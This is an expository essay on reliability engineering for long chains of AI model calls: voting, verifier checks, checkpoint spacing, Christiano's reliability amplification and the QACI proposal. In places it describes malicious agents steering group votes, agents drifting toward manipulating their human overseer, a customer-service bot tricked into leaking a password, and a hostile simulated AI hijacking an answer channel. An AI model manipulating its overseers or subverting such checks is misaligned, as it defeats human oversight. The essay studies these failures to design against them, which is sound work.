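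### Comparison, independence and intent

Voting works only if the answers can be compared. It is easy to check whether two signals on a wire match, but two good essays on the same question may not share a single sentence. Christiano's work on reliability amplification had to work around this problem.

Redundancy also needs independent errors. Von Neumann assumed that every component fails with the same probability whatever its inputs and history, which he called "an unrealistic assumption". Even a small departure from it can invalidate the estimates for a long chain. Suppose ε is one in a thousand and one error in a hundred has a cause that affects all copies of a step alike. A million-step chain then has ten such errors on average and will almost certainly fail, whether each step has five copies or five thousand. To keep the risk from shared errors at 1%, they could make up no more than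 one error in 100,000.

The probabilities above also assume that failures are accidental. Five copies reach a wrong majority by accident once in 100 million votes, but three saboteurs among them can produce one whenever they choose. Some constructions tolerate a limited number of deliberate faults. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* considers an adversary who replaces a component's output with one of its inputs. It shows how to convert a balanced tree of AND and OR components with d levels into one with 4d + 10e levels that still gives the right result if the adversary corrupts up to e components of each type on every path. A tree of 20 levels would need 130 to withstand five corrupted components of each type per path. The guarantee holds only if the adversary can reach no more than a few members on each path, so it doesn't cover a corrupting message that every copy reads.

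## What voting, checking and checkpoints cost on a long chain

Every extra copy, check or retry requires another model call, and these calls add up over a million steps. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) worked out how many calls each kind of protection needs. They assume a chain of n steps that each fail with probability ε, where no later step repairs an undetected error, and they require the whole chain to fail with probability at most δ.

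The number of copies needed for voting also depends on γ, the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If copies give the right answer 55% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, γ is 0.1.

### Voting without feedback

Suppose m copies answer each step and the most common answer goes forward. The chance that a particular wrong answer catches up with the right one is at most e^(−mγ²/2). If there is only one wrong alternative, each step's risk stays below δ/n, and the chain's below δ, with

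m = (2/γ²) ln(n/δ)

votes per step, where ln is the natural logarithm. The whole chain takes n times as many. With A possible wrong answers, An replaces n inside the logarithm.

The factor 1/γ² is familiar from opinion polls, where detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many respondents. The logarithm comes from the length of the chain and grows slowly. With γ at 0.1 and δ at 1%, a chain of 1,000 steps needs about 2,300 votes per step and a chain of a million steps about 3,700. The formula overestimates the votes needed when copies are reliable. For copies that err once in 1,000 tries, it gives 37 votes per step on the million-step chain, although five are enough. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* notes that the cost of MAKER, a system that completed a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle by voting, also grows almost in proportion to the number of steps.

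Zhao and colleagues proved that, in general, even a cleverer rule can't avoid the logarithm. Their proof uses a path that forks in two at every step, with a hidden coin flip deciding which branch is right. A call to the model returns the right branch with probability (1 + γ)/2 and the other branch otherwise. After a wrong turn, the forks look exactly like those on the right path, because they also have hidden right branches and calls about them are just as accurate. Since the branches also never rejoin, later steps can't reveal an earlier mistake, and each decision has to rest on the votes at that fork.

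With an average of m votes at a fork, any rule picks the wrong branch with probability at least ¼e^(−3γ²m). If m stays fixed while the path gets longer, these errors accumulate like any others, so m has to grow with the logarithm of n. Saving votes at some forks to spend them at others doesn't help, because the neglected forks add more risk than the others lose. For γ up to ½ and δ up to ¼, the total number of calls is on average at least

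(n/4γ²) ln(n/8δ).

In the example with a million steps and a lead of 0.1, that is about 410 votes per step. The lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of nine, but both grow as n γ⁻² log(n/δ).

The proof covers only rules that never go back. Real work often reveals old mistakes, as when a program won't run or the accounts don't balance, and then a chain may need fewer votes. Going back can help even when the evidence is imperfect. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write a text piece by piece while a second program scores the unfinished text. It shows that even a slight bias in the scores can distort the finished texts increasingly as they get longer. The proposed remedy is to erase the latest piece with a probability that depends on the scores. If the scores of finished texts are right, this gives the right mix of texts in the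 long run, despite errors in the scores of unfinished ones.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is the most common one, which happens often on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. One such step is enough to ruin a chain, and adding more voters doesn't prevent it.

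### Checking every step

Now suppose that a perfect check can tell whether a result is correct, and that it costs c times as much as a call. Each attempt costs 1 + c and succeeds with probability 1 − ε, so a step takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average, and the chain costs

n(1 + c)/(1 − ε).

With checking, the number of calls per step doesn't grow with the logarithm of the path's length, as it does with voting. At forks where the model is right 55% of the time, a check that takes one call brings the total to 3.6 calls per step, whether the path has ten forks or a billion. Voting needs enough samples to distinguish a small lead from chance, whereas a check can identify the right answer the first time it turns up. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives a similar comparison for single questions, where voting needs on the order of 1/γ² samples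 and choosing the best sample with a verifier needs only 1/γ.

Real checks make two kinds of mistake. Let p_a be the chance that a check accepts a wrong result, and p_r the chance that it rejects a right one. Suppose t independent checks must all accept a result, and that the model tries again until they do. The accepted result is then wrong with some probability q, given by

q/(1 − q) = ε/(1 − ε) × (p_a/(1 − p_r))^t.

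Each check multiplies the odds of an error by p_a/(1 − p_r). A check that accepts 10% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones cuts the odds by a factor of 9.5. If ε is one in a thousand, one such check per step still leaves a million-step chain with about 105 undetected errors on average. It takes six checks per step to bring the chain's risk of an undetected error below 1%.

Language models can be much worse checkers than that. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a standard set of mathematics problems. At those rates, each check cuts the odds of a wrong answer by a factor of only 2.5, so the same chain would need 13 checks per step. Even a right answer would seldom pass all 13, so each step would take about ten attempts. If a check takes as much compute as a call, the total is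 about 65 calls per step, even if checking stops at the first rejection. A vote among five copies is about as reliable and takes five calls, provided that the answers are easy to compare and the copies err independently. Checks are more efficient than voting when they are accurate and take little compute, or when the right answer has only a small lead in the vote.

The waste from false rejections also grows with the length n of the chain. If every check must accept a result, the number of calls grows as a power of n greater than 1. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* shows that letting a majority of the checks decide keeps the number of calls to order n log n, as long as most checks accept right results and reject wrong ones.

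### Checks that miss the same errors

The odds formula assumes that every wrong result has the same chance of passing each check. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) instead lets that chance vary from one wrong answer to another. The wrong answers that pass the first check tend to be the ones most likely to pass again, so each further check catches a smaller share of them. In Han's main example, half of all answers start out wrong, and a check accepts every right answer and, on average, 30% of wrong ones. After ten independent checks, about six in a million accepted answers would be wrong. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between checks of the same wrong answer, 1.8% would be wrong, about 3,000 times as many. These figures come from calculations and simulations, not measurements of real checkers.

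Repeating a check won't remove a kind of mistake that the checker never notices, just as voting can't remove an error that all the copies share. Retrying doesn't help either. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes this limit for models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests, because some wrong programs also pass.

Extra checks can even do harm. Right answers also differ in how easily they pass, and more wrong answers than right ones may pass almost every time. In another of Han's examples, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 50% without checks to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty.

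One reason to expect shared blind spots is that models are more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images and were not told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Han therefore recommends using a different kind of check, such as a model from another family or an outside source of evidence, rather than repeating the same one.

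### Regenerating until enough checkers approve

A filter can accept an output without unanimous approval. Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* describes a scheme called repeated checking with regeneration, in which several copies of a model judge an output separately. If too few approve, the generator discards it and writes a new one. Unlike a vote on the answer itself, this doesn't require good outputs to resemble each other or to outnumber bad ones.

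Let b be the share of outputs that are bad, and let P_b and P_g be the chances that a bad and a good output get enough approvals. The share of released outputs that are bad is

bP_b/(bP_b + (1 − b)P_g).

With N checkers, each costing c times as much as one run of the generator, the average cost of a released output, in generator runs, is (1 + Nc) divided by the chance that any given output passes.

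For their first test, Watts and Sokol gave GPT-4o-mini an algebra problem that it nearly always solved, then told it that the answer was wrong and suggested another. It gave in or went wrong in some other way 62 times out of 100. Checkers approved 21% of the bad answers and 73% of the good ones, and each check cost 29% as much as an answer. With six checkers per answer, the failure rate fell to 15.6% over 1,000 released answers, and each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formula yields the predicted failure rate of 15.5% only with a threshold of three. A threshold of four should have cut the failure rate to about 3.7%, at nearly nine times the unchecked cost.

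In the second test, a customer service bot built on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a customer trying to extract it. Without checks, it leaked the password in 11 of 50 replies. With six checkers, 3.2% of released replies were unsafe. This test has the same discrepancy in the threshold.

Watts and Sokol also estimated the cost of much lower failure rates. If all bad outputs are equally likely to be approved, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate adds about four times the cost of an unchecked answer in the algebra test. Their more cautious estimate gives each sampled output its own approval rate. Each tenfold reduction then adds about 10 times the unchecked cost in the algebra test and 13 times in the password test. On this estimate, a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as no checking in the algebra test and 160 times as much in the password test.

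Those last figures are long extrapolations from 100 and 50 sampled outputs. Watts and Sokol proved that failures keep falling exponentially with cost if the output that checkers approve most often is a good one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when the number of possible outputs is enormous. A single rare but very convincing bad output would eventually make up most of what gets through, and a sample of 100 could easily miss it.

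### How far apart to put checkpoints

If steps rarely fail, checking each one is wasteful. A chain can instead run k steps, check the result, and return to the last checkpoint if something is wrong. Such a stretch costs k + c and is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^k, so it takes (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. Dividing by k gives the cost per step:

(1 + c/k)(1 − ε)^(−k).

When errors are rare, this is roughly 1 + c/k + εk. The term c/k is the price of the checks and εk is the price of repeated work. The product of the two is cε whatever the spacing, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

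k = √(c/ε).

The exact optimum that Zhao and colleagues derived is ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β is −ln(1 − ε). With ε at one in a thousand and a check that costs one call, it is about 31 steps:

| Steps between checks | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 31 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 172% |
| 10,000 | more than 2,000,000% |

Setting the spacing moderately too short or too long adds little extra work, but leaving far too many steps unchecked adds an enormous amount. If ε falls to one in a million, the best spacing is about 1,000 steps and the extra work is only 0.2%.

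Computer engineers have long used a similar square-root rule, due to J. W. Young, to decide how often to save work on machines that crash. Its saves are √2 times as far apart, because a crash is obvious at once and destroys half a stretch of work on average, whereas a silent error is found only at the next check and spoils the whole stretch. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) puts a check directly before a save, so there is always a correct state to return to.

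The rule requires a check that takes the same amount of work however long the stretch is. If the checker has to reread every step, and its work is proportional to k, checking after each step is best. The steps don't have to be independent. If the chance of a first error at each step stays between two limits whatever has happened before, the total work stays between the totals at those limits. Going back to a checkpoint must also be harmless, but in tests that Wang and colleagues cite, at least half of simple retries repeated an action that had already taken effect.

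Combining local checks on individual steps with checkpoints on whole stretches can take fewer calls than using either alone. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps and an ε of 5%. A local check takes 0.2 calls, accepts 1% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones, while a checkpoint takes two calls and checks a whole stretch perfectly. With checkpoints alone, the chain uses 1.81 calls per step. With two local checks per step and no checkpoints, it uses 1.63 and a small risk of failure remains. With one local check per step and a checkpoint every 51 steps, it uses 1.41 and no errors are left at the end.

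### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested these predictions on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In each chain, the model had to multiply a number by a constant, add another constant and keep the last 16 digits, 16 times in a row. On a separate set of chains, they measured an error rate of 4.9% per step, which predicts that an unprotected chain will succeed 45% of the time. Unprotected chains succeeded in 51 of 100 trials, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

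They then added perfect checks, assuming that each check took one, four or 16 calls. Of the spacings they tried, four steps used the fewest calls when a check took one call, eight when it took four, and 16 when it took 16, as predicted. They also compared voting, step-by-step checks, checkpoints and a combination on 100 new chains each, aiming for a failure rate of at most 10%. Using a rule fixed in advance, they chose a check every four steps. That policy failed on one of its 100 chains and used the fewest calls of those that met the target. It used the equivalent of 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as forecast, compared with 16 for an unprotected chain.

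However, an ordinary program did the checking on these chains. It combined the constants of each stretch into a single multiplication and addition, so it could have worked out the answer without the model. The experiment confirms the arithmetic of spacing the checks, but it can't show that a language model would find the errors.

A model did act as checker in a second experiment, with chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem used the answer to the one before. When GPT-6 Astra got one problem at a time, with only the earlier answer it needed, and a checker accepted or rejected each result, it solved all 70 test chains. When it got the whole chain in a single call, it reached the right final answer in 65. This is weak evidence, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The first method also split up the work, so the checker alone may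 not explain the difference. A third method, which went step by step but included the full history in every call, solved 67 chains and used 11 times as much input text as the method with the checker.

The arithmetic chains also did not fit the theory's simplifying assumption that the error rate is constant. Error rates varied sharply from one state to another, and a model with a separate rate for each state predicted failures much better than one with a single average. This variation can make voting much less effective. If every step has a 4.9% chance of error and wrong copies agree, a vote of 15 is wrong about once in six million tries. If one step in ten has a 49% chance of error and the rest have none, the vote is wrong 4.7% of the time, even though the average error rate is the same. In a small trial, 15 votes per step got all 96 steps of six chains right, which rules out the worst cases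 for this task but not an error rate of one or two per cent.

Checkers also responded differently to the model's natural mistakes than to errors the researchers had planted, so a checker's results on planted errors may not reliably predict how well it will work in use.

Uneven error rates do help a designer who knows the weak steps, because the checks can be concentrated there. *Sherlock* (2025), a system for running chains of model calls, finds error-prone steps by testing how changes to them affect the result, and attaches checkers only to those. It carries on with later steps while a check runs and returns to the last verified output if the check fails. This cut running time by up to 49% compared with waiting for each check, and its choice of checkers cost 26% less than one made by a search-based method.

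## Christiano's argument that groups can be made more reliable than their members

Votes and checks can protect a process whose members' capabilities stay fixed. Christiano wanted the members to keep getting more capable, and in 2016 he pointed out that each improvement also makes failure more likely. His solution alternates between an operation that makes agents stronger but less reliable and one that makes them more reliable but somewhat weaker.

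### Why stronger groups fail more often

The strengthening step is capability amplification, which uses many calls to a weak agent to build a slower but better one. In an example from *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), someone asks whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the weak agent doesn't know. But it can answer simpler questions about how to measure solubility and how much of each dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar). From these answers, the person asking can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble. As in IDA, a new agent then learns to give such answers directly and serves as the weak agent in the next round.

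The answer about sugar depends on the answers behind it. A team that makes ten calls, each with a 1% chance of spoiling the result, produces a bad result about 10% of the time. If the next agent has that 10% error rate, a team that calls it ten times produces a bad result about 63% of the time. Starting with better agents only delays the problem. An error rate of one in a million grows to 63% in six rounds, and one in a billion in nine.

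The danger is greatest when each new agent learns by imitation, because it copies the team's bad behaviour along with the good. Learning by trial and error from an overseer's scores gives some protection. If the overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and gives bad scores 1% of the time, the average score of any action changes by at most 0.01, so an agent trained to get a high average should still avoid actions that the overseer nearly always scores low. Christiano thought such agents might need further protection, since training never finds the best behaviour exactly.

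### Three agents and a vote

Christiano wanted to build a reliable group out of agents that are each "ε-close to a benign policy". A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation. An agent following a benign policy may be incompetent, but it doesn't work against the people it is supposed to serve. An agent is ε-close to a benign policy if the probability of any outcome differs by at most ε from what it would be under that policy.

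He pictured this as a random draw made before the agent starts work. With probability 1 − ε the agent follows a benign policy in every situation, and with probability ε it follows an adversary's policy. Reliability amplification is the task of combining such agents into a group that is about as capable as a single agent and much less likely to be bad.

One commenter asked why failures would be random, when one would expect particular inputs to trigger them. Christiano treated such triggered failures as a separate problem, security amplification. Another commenter pointed out that the three agents can't be identical, because copies of one model would all be good or all be bad. Each agent therefore has to be produced independently, for example by a separate training run.

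In Christiano's procedure, three agents talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the group picks at random from those with the most approvals.

If all three agents are benign, the action will be benign too. If two or three are bad, the group will probably fail, but the chance of having that many bad members is only about 3ε². Having exactly one bad member is much more likely, with a probability of about 3ε. In that case, picking one of the three proposals at random would select the bad one a third of the time, so the group would fail with probability ε, just like a single agent. To do better, the two benign members have to recognise each other, or recognise good proposals, more often than chance.

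Suppose that benign members always approve each other's proposals, and that each of them mistakenly approves a bad proposal with probability m. The bad member approves only its own. If neither benign member makes a mistake, the bad proposal gets one approval and the others get two each. If one makes a mistake, all three proposals tie, and the bad one wins a third of the time. If both do, it wins outright. Altogether, the group fails with probability of about

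(m² + 2m)ε + 3ε².

| Chance that a benign member approves a bad proposal | Group's failure rate if ε is 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 0.0023% |
| 10% | 0.021% |
| 41% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.125% |

Even a 1% rate of mistaken approvals makes the group fail almost eight times as often as it would with perfect judgement. At 10%, the vote makes the group about five times as reliable as a single agent, and above 41% it makes the group less reliable than a single agent. Christiano expected real groups to reduce the failure rate only by some constant factor, though he hoped the factor would be large.

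A series of decisions is harder to make reliable than a single one. Three architects might each have a different house in mind and vote on where to put the staircase. The winning position makes sense only as part of the winner's design, and the other two don't know how that design continues, so from then on the winner is effectively working alone. If an architect goes wrong on 0.1% of decisions, one working alone has a 9.5% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 decisions. A perfect vote of three on every decision would reduce that chance to about 0.03%.

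The architects need a common design to get that benefit. Christiano requires that for any private plan one member could form, the group can form a shared plan that serves the same purpose, so that the others can carry on if one member fails. It would also be enough for any two members to share a plan, provided the third could judge between them if one later failed.

### How this differs from ordinary redundancy

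Unlike the copies in an ordinary vote, Christiano's agents may face questions with many acceptable answers, so they have to reach an agreement before they can vote for it. In his example, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. A thousand copies would give each answer about ten times, including the bad one, so counting wouldn't help. If the copies with good answers also can't agree at all, there may be no way to identify the bad one, and no scheme can reduce the error below 1%. Christiano concluded that reliability amplification is impossible without some assumption that good agents can reach agreement.

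The members' abilities also have to be roughly balanced. If two friendly humans deliberate with a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence will probably influence the result far more than they do. If one bad member can always control a group of three, the group fails with probability about 3ε, roughly three times as often as a single agent.

A bad member can do damage even if its own proposal never wins, because its vote can decide between the other two proposals. Either of those may have a flaw its benign author missed. If the bad member is no cleverer than the others, they can counter this by favouring the better proposal. But a much cleverer bad member can pick the proposal with the more harmful flaw without the others noticing.

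Finally, deliberation leaves less time for the problem itself, because Christiano's agents have to use part of their limited time to argue and criticise proposals. An ordinary vote of three uses three times as much computing, but each copy works as well as before. Christiano didn't know whether anything could make up for the lost time.

### Balancing capability against reliability

A simple model shows when the two operations can work together. Suppose the strengthening step multiplies the error by 10, and a perfect vote of three then turns an error of ε into 3ε². The error after one round is

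3 × (10ε)² = 300ε².

Each round therefore squares 300ε, which shrinks faster and faster if it starts below 1 and grows if it starts above 1. The boundary is an error rate of 1/300, or about 0.33%.

| Rounds completed | Start at 0.1% | Start at 0.3% | Start at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.27% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.0027% | 0.22% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.00002% | 0.14% | practically certain |
| 4 | 1 in 70 billion | 0.06% | practically certain |

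The simple formula overstates large errors. An exact calculation for the last column gives 2.6%, 13% and 86% after the first three rounds, and near-certain failure after the fourth.

Voting before combining results reduces the error rate. Ten votes of three take 30 calls, the same as three teams of ten, but voting first gives an error rate of 10 × 3ε² = 30ε². This raises the threshold below which the starting agents' error rate shrinks to 1/30. An error rate of 1% now falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.027% after two. Christiano's code used this order.

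Larger teams need more reliable agents. If a team relies on b results and any bad one spoils its work, the starting error must be below 1/(3b) when the votes come first and below 1/(3b²) when the vote comes last. Christiano imagined a person consulting an agent thousands of times in an hour. With 1,000 consultations, the limit would be one in 3,000 with the votes first and one in three million with the vote last.

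These boundaries exist because a perfect vote squares the error. If a vote only divides the error by a constant, the starting error no longer determines whether the error grows or shrinks. For example, when benign members approve 10% of bad proposals, a vote cuts the error about fivefold. If the strengthening step then multiplies the error by 10, it doubles every round, and a starting error of one in a million grows to near-certain failure after about 20 rounds. With the same strengthening step, a vote that cut the error twentyfold would halve it every round, whatever the starting error.

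A group can make up for a weak vote by voting more often, but each vote reduces its capability. Suppose that a vote divides the error by R and costs an amount Δ of capability, while a strengthening step multiplies the error by R′ and adds Δ′. Undoing the damage of one strengthening step takes log R′/log R votes, so the group gains overall if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

With R at 5 and R′ at 10, each strengthening step requires 1.43 votes on average, so each vote can reduce capability by at most 70% of what a step adds. Christiano considered it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure could satisfy this condition.

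If votes square the error rate, good enough agents can benefit from voting even when each vote greatly reduces their capability. Suppose one vote cancels the capability gained in three strengthening steps. The group could take four steps between votes, which would multiply the error rate by 10,000. Together, the four steps and the vote turn an error rate of ε into 300 million × ε², so both capability and reliability improve if ε starts below one in 300 million.

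Christiano also noted that the human's reliability and the training process limit how reliable the agents can become. If training adds 0.05 percentage points to the error rate in every round of the original loop, with the vote last, the rate settles at about 0.06%, provided it starts below 0.27%. If training adds more than about 0.083 points per round, the error rate grows wherever it starts.

Christiano didn't present the scheme as a finished solution. He wrote that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to attempts to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

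### Imperfect copies

In practice, the members would be AI predictions of a person, and small uncertainties in those predictions can matter when many are combined. The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor gave an example in which a person will answer 0 to one question and 1 to another, but the AI can't predict which answer goes with which question. The real answers always add up to 1. If the AI predicts each answer separately as a coin flip, the predicted answers add up to 0 a quarter of the time and to 2 another quarter, even though each prediction is the best available.

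Taylor gave up on predicting exactly what a large HCH tree would say, but she still thought a tree of imperfect predictions could be useful, as a collaboration between clones with slightly different personalities. To stop local errors from spreading, she suggested sampling several answers to each question and taking a majority vote. This can remove rare errors, but it doesn't help when the AI's answers are evenly split. If the AI assigns equal probability to red and blue as Bob's favourite colour, a vote of 1,001 clones is no more reliable than one clone's answer.

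In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how quickly the safety guarantees weaken as copies become less exact. He was fairly comfortable with a copy that was five IQ points duller than Christiano but otherwise behaved exactly like him. He didn't have that confidence in a copy that people merely couldn't tell apart from a human, because it might differ in harmful ways that they couldn't detect. Passing as human doesn't establish that an agent is ε-close to benign, because ε-closeness limits the probability of every bad outcome, including those that nobody would notice.

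Yudkowsky also estimated how hard it would be to find a malicious predictor among many candidates. He imagined a bureaucracy that sends a quadrillion messages and could be corrupted by tampering with a billion of them. A bad predictor would need to move only about a millionth of its probability to harmful messages. Comparing its predictions with a million real samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, would reduce its odds by a factor of only about 2.7. Seven million samples would reduce them about a thousandfold. Because some of a million bad predictors would pass by chance, he put the number of samples needed at 14 million.

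Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, the number of samples per bad predictor could stay constant. But he had become pessimistic about using large pools of predictors, partly because even a million might not be enough. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and said even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom the approach.

More importantly, he expected the copies to be imperfect. They could make all sorts of mistakes, as long as they weren't pursuing harmful goals of their own. A less accurate copy would then make the system less competent but not hostile. To keep out harmful goals, he relied on stronger agents inspecting the reasoning of weaker ones, and on training methods aimed at worst-case behaviour. He said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either this kind of oversight or reliability was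 impossible.

The dispute continued in the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). Edouard Harris summarised Yudkowsky as arguing that the main risk comes from errors in copying a person, even random ones, and not from that person's character. Harris's summary also said that by the time anyone could copy a person accurately enough, someone else would have built a powerful AI by an easier method. Yudkowsky said this was close to his view. He added that sufficiently complicated arrangements would break even a faithful copy, but that he expected HCH to fail long before then.

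Voting handles random errors best, so they alone don't defeat Christiano's scheme. The objection is stronger if the first usable copies have an error rate above the error boundary, or if making them accurate enough takes too long.

### Whether alignment carries over from round to round

Reliable members don't guarantee a safe group. Yudkowsky pointed out that good people could each operate one small part of a machine without understanding what the machine does, so their goodness wouldn't make the machine good. He doubted that people who could learn algebra in a day, but not calculus, could invent an advanced training method for neural networks unless they were following a program they didn't understand. Voting on each small operation would make that program run more accurately, even if the program was harmful.

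Christiano agreed that a system of aligned parts isn't automatically aligned. His plan was to start with agents that don't optimise for harmful ends, combine them without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He thought his main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far difficult thinking can be split into safe pieces, and he suggested testing this on simple tasks.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, questioned what it means to preserve alignment from one round to the next. An agent may be safe only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for instance, may serve its users well as long as it can't influence which messages people send. Showing that its successor filters spam just as safely wouldn't show that the successor is safe with harder tasks and more options, which each generation of agents gets in Christiano's scheme.

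Armstrong also described how manipulation could develop even if no agent starts out malicious. Suppose a person asks several agents for a plan and stops as soon as one produces something she likes. Training the next agent on this process rewards whatever wins her approval fastest. After a few rounds, the agents might be extremely good at manipulating her. A vote among them would then favour the manipulative answer because they share the same bias, even if they never conspired.

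A commenter replied that Christiano wanted the agents to learn corrigibility and didn't expect them to learn a complete set of human values. Corrigibility roughly means trying to help the user and keeping the user in control. It may be easier to learn and less sensitive to small errors, though the commenter admitted that this advantage might not be real. Armstrong remained doubtful, partly because human values are inconsistent.

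By the time Armstrong published these criticisms, Christiano had offered a $10,000 prize for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One entrant assumed that reliability amplification worked and still predicted failure. A vote can remove errors that aligned agents recognise, but each new agent may learn a slightly distorted version of corrigibility that nobody notices. Voting then keeps the group close to the latest version rather than the original, so small changes can accumulate over many rounds. The entrant didn't measure how large these changes would be. Voting can remove changes that are rare and independent between agents, but not a change that all the voters have inherited.

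### A badly put question at the top

A tree of helpers also depends on the person at the top asking for the right thing. In a later discussion of HCH, a critic who had worked in and around bureaucracies argued that no amount of delegation can help if that person fails to communicate what they want. In software projects, a manager may explain the whole problem to a team that wants to help, and the team may still build the wrong product, because the written request only approximates what the manager wants and the team can't observe that directly.

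Voting doesn't help if every voter reads the same misleading question. If the first question is misleading 1% of the time and nobody can correct it, the final answer will be wrong at least 1% of the time, however reliable the helpers are.

A defender of HCH replied that the person at the top shouldn't divide an important question immediately. She could send it unchanged to many teams, have them try different approaches, and ask others to criticise their work. Helpers could trace their instructions back to the original request and point out any ambiguity at every step. More than 99% of the tree's effort could go to such precautions.

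The critic answered that the person would first have to know which precautions were needed. She could ask a separate tree which questions to ask, but that tree would face the same problem, and she couldn't tell whether its list was complete unless she already knew what was missing. Similarly, someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious impostor may be unable to choose a good judge of experts.

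The defender still expected a carefully selected team, with time and good tools, to find most of the necessary precautions. He conceded that this gave him only moderate confidence, and that the case was harder to make for IDA, which lacks the resources for such elaborate arrangements.

Asking about ambiguity is the most promising part of the reply because it can expose failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. A helper who notices that "the best transit system" could mean the cheapest or the fastest can send the question back. This approach still fails when the wording seems clear to everyone but doesn't express what the person wanted.

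## The case of one person questioned millions of times in a row

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) puts the person at the top in every other position too. Its inventor, Tamsin Leake, a co-founder of the research group Orthogonal, wanted to give a powerful AI a mathematically exact goal. She argued that a superintelligent AI could interpret an informal goal in whatever way made its job easiest. Writing as carado (2023) in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, she called QACI her group's best candidate for such an exact goal.

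Because nobody can write down human values as a formula, QACI's formula identifies a person and defines the goal as whatever she would have settled on after thinking for as long as she liked.

### How one day becomes a million

In Leake's example, the person is called Cindy. A program on her computer generates a gigabyte of random data, which Leake calls the question, and shows it to her. Cindy, who knows how the whole scheme works, then has a fixed time to write a file in reply before the AI starts. This was a day in the first version of the proposal and about a week in a later one.

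The AI must maximise the utility function (a formula that scores outcomes by how good they are) that Cindy would have returned if her file had asked what the utility function should be. The random data serves as a serial number. It is so long that it almost certainly exists nowhere else, so the goal's definition can use it to identify this computer at this moment and specify other text in its place. The interval is over before the AI starts, so the AI can't pressure Cindy into giving it an easier goal. The AI doesn't have to simulate her in full detail if it can make good guesses about what she would write.

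A day is far too short for the task, but instead of a finished utility function, Cindy may reply with a mathematical expression that includes another question to herself. So the first simulated Cindy writes down her early ideas and asks what she would have answered if she had read them that morning. The second Cindy starts the same day with no memory of the first, reads the notes, adds a little and calls a third. The chain ends when one of them returns an answer that contains no further question. Leake didn't fix its length in advance. Any Cindy can also start several chains at once, though Leake expected the user to call herself mostly in sequence.

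Only the notes pass from one layer to the next. They can include software that later Cindys use and improve. A full one-gigabyte file holds about a billion letters, but someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, less than a thousandth of the file.

There is also a logical limit. A commenter pointed out that the language Cindy writes in can't allow every possible call to herself. For instance, if she answered a question with "one more than the answer to this question", no number could be the answer.

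### A truck, a cup of coffee and a hostile machine

Another commenter asked what happens when something goes wrong deep in the line, and gave three examples. In the first, millions of layers down, a truck hits Cindy while she is out walking, so she never starts the next layer. In the second, a million layers later, she drops a coffee cup on the keyboard. The resulting gibberish happens to count as mathematics, and the AI sets out to maximise whatever it describes. In the third, somebody inside one of the simulated days builds a hostile AI, which works out that it is in a simulation, breaks into the answer channel and tells the real AI to make as many paperclips as possible.

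All the simulated Cindys live through the same stretch of time, which the real Cindy got through safely, since otherwise the AI would never have started. This rules out any accident that would have happened whatever she read, but not much else. The real Cindy had a file of noise and little to do, while the simulated ones spend the day on a very hard problem and may take walks that she never took.

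In a simple line, one bad interval can ruin the result. Any Cindy can also end the line, so if a spilled coffee or a hostile machine produces something that counts as a finished answer, no later Cindy can correct it.

### A thousand Cindys in every layer

Leake replied that each layer could ask 1,000 Cindys 1,000 slight variations of the question. A convolutional network, a type of trained program best known for image recognition, might then ignore missing or garbled answers and pass on the rest. The process would depend on a small number of Cindys only at the very start. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* describes a version without the trained network, in which the user sets up huge graphs of calls to herself. If one Cindy returns nonsense, later Cindys notice and work with the other answers.

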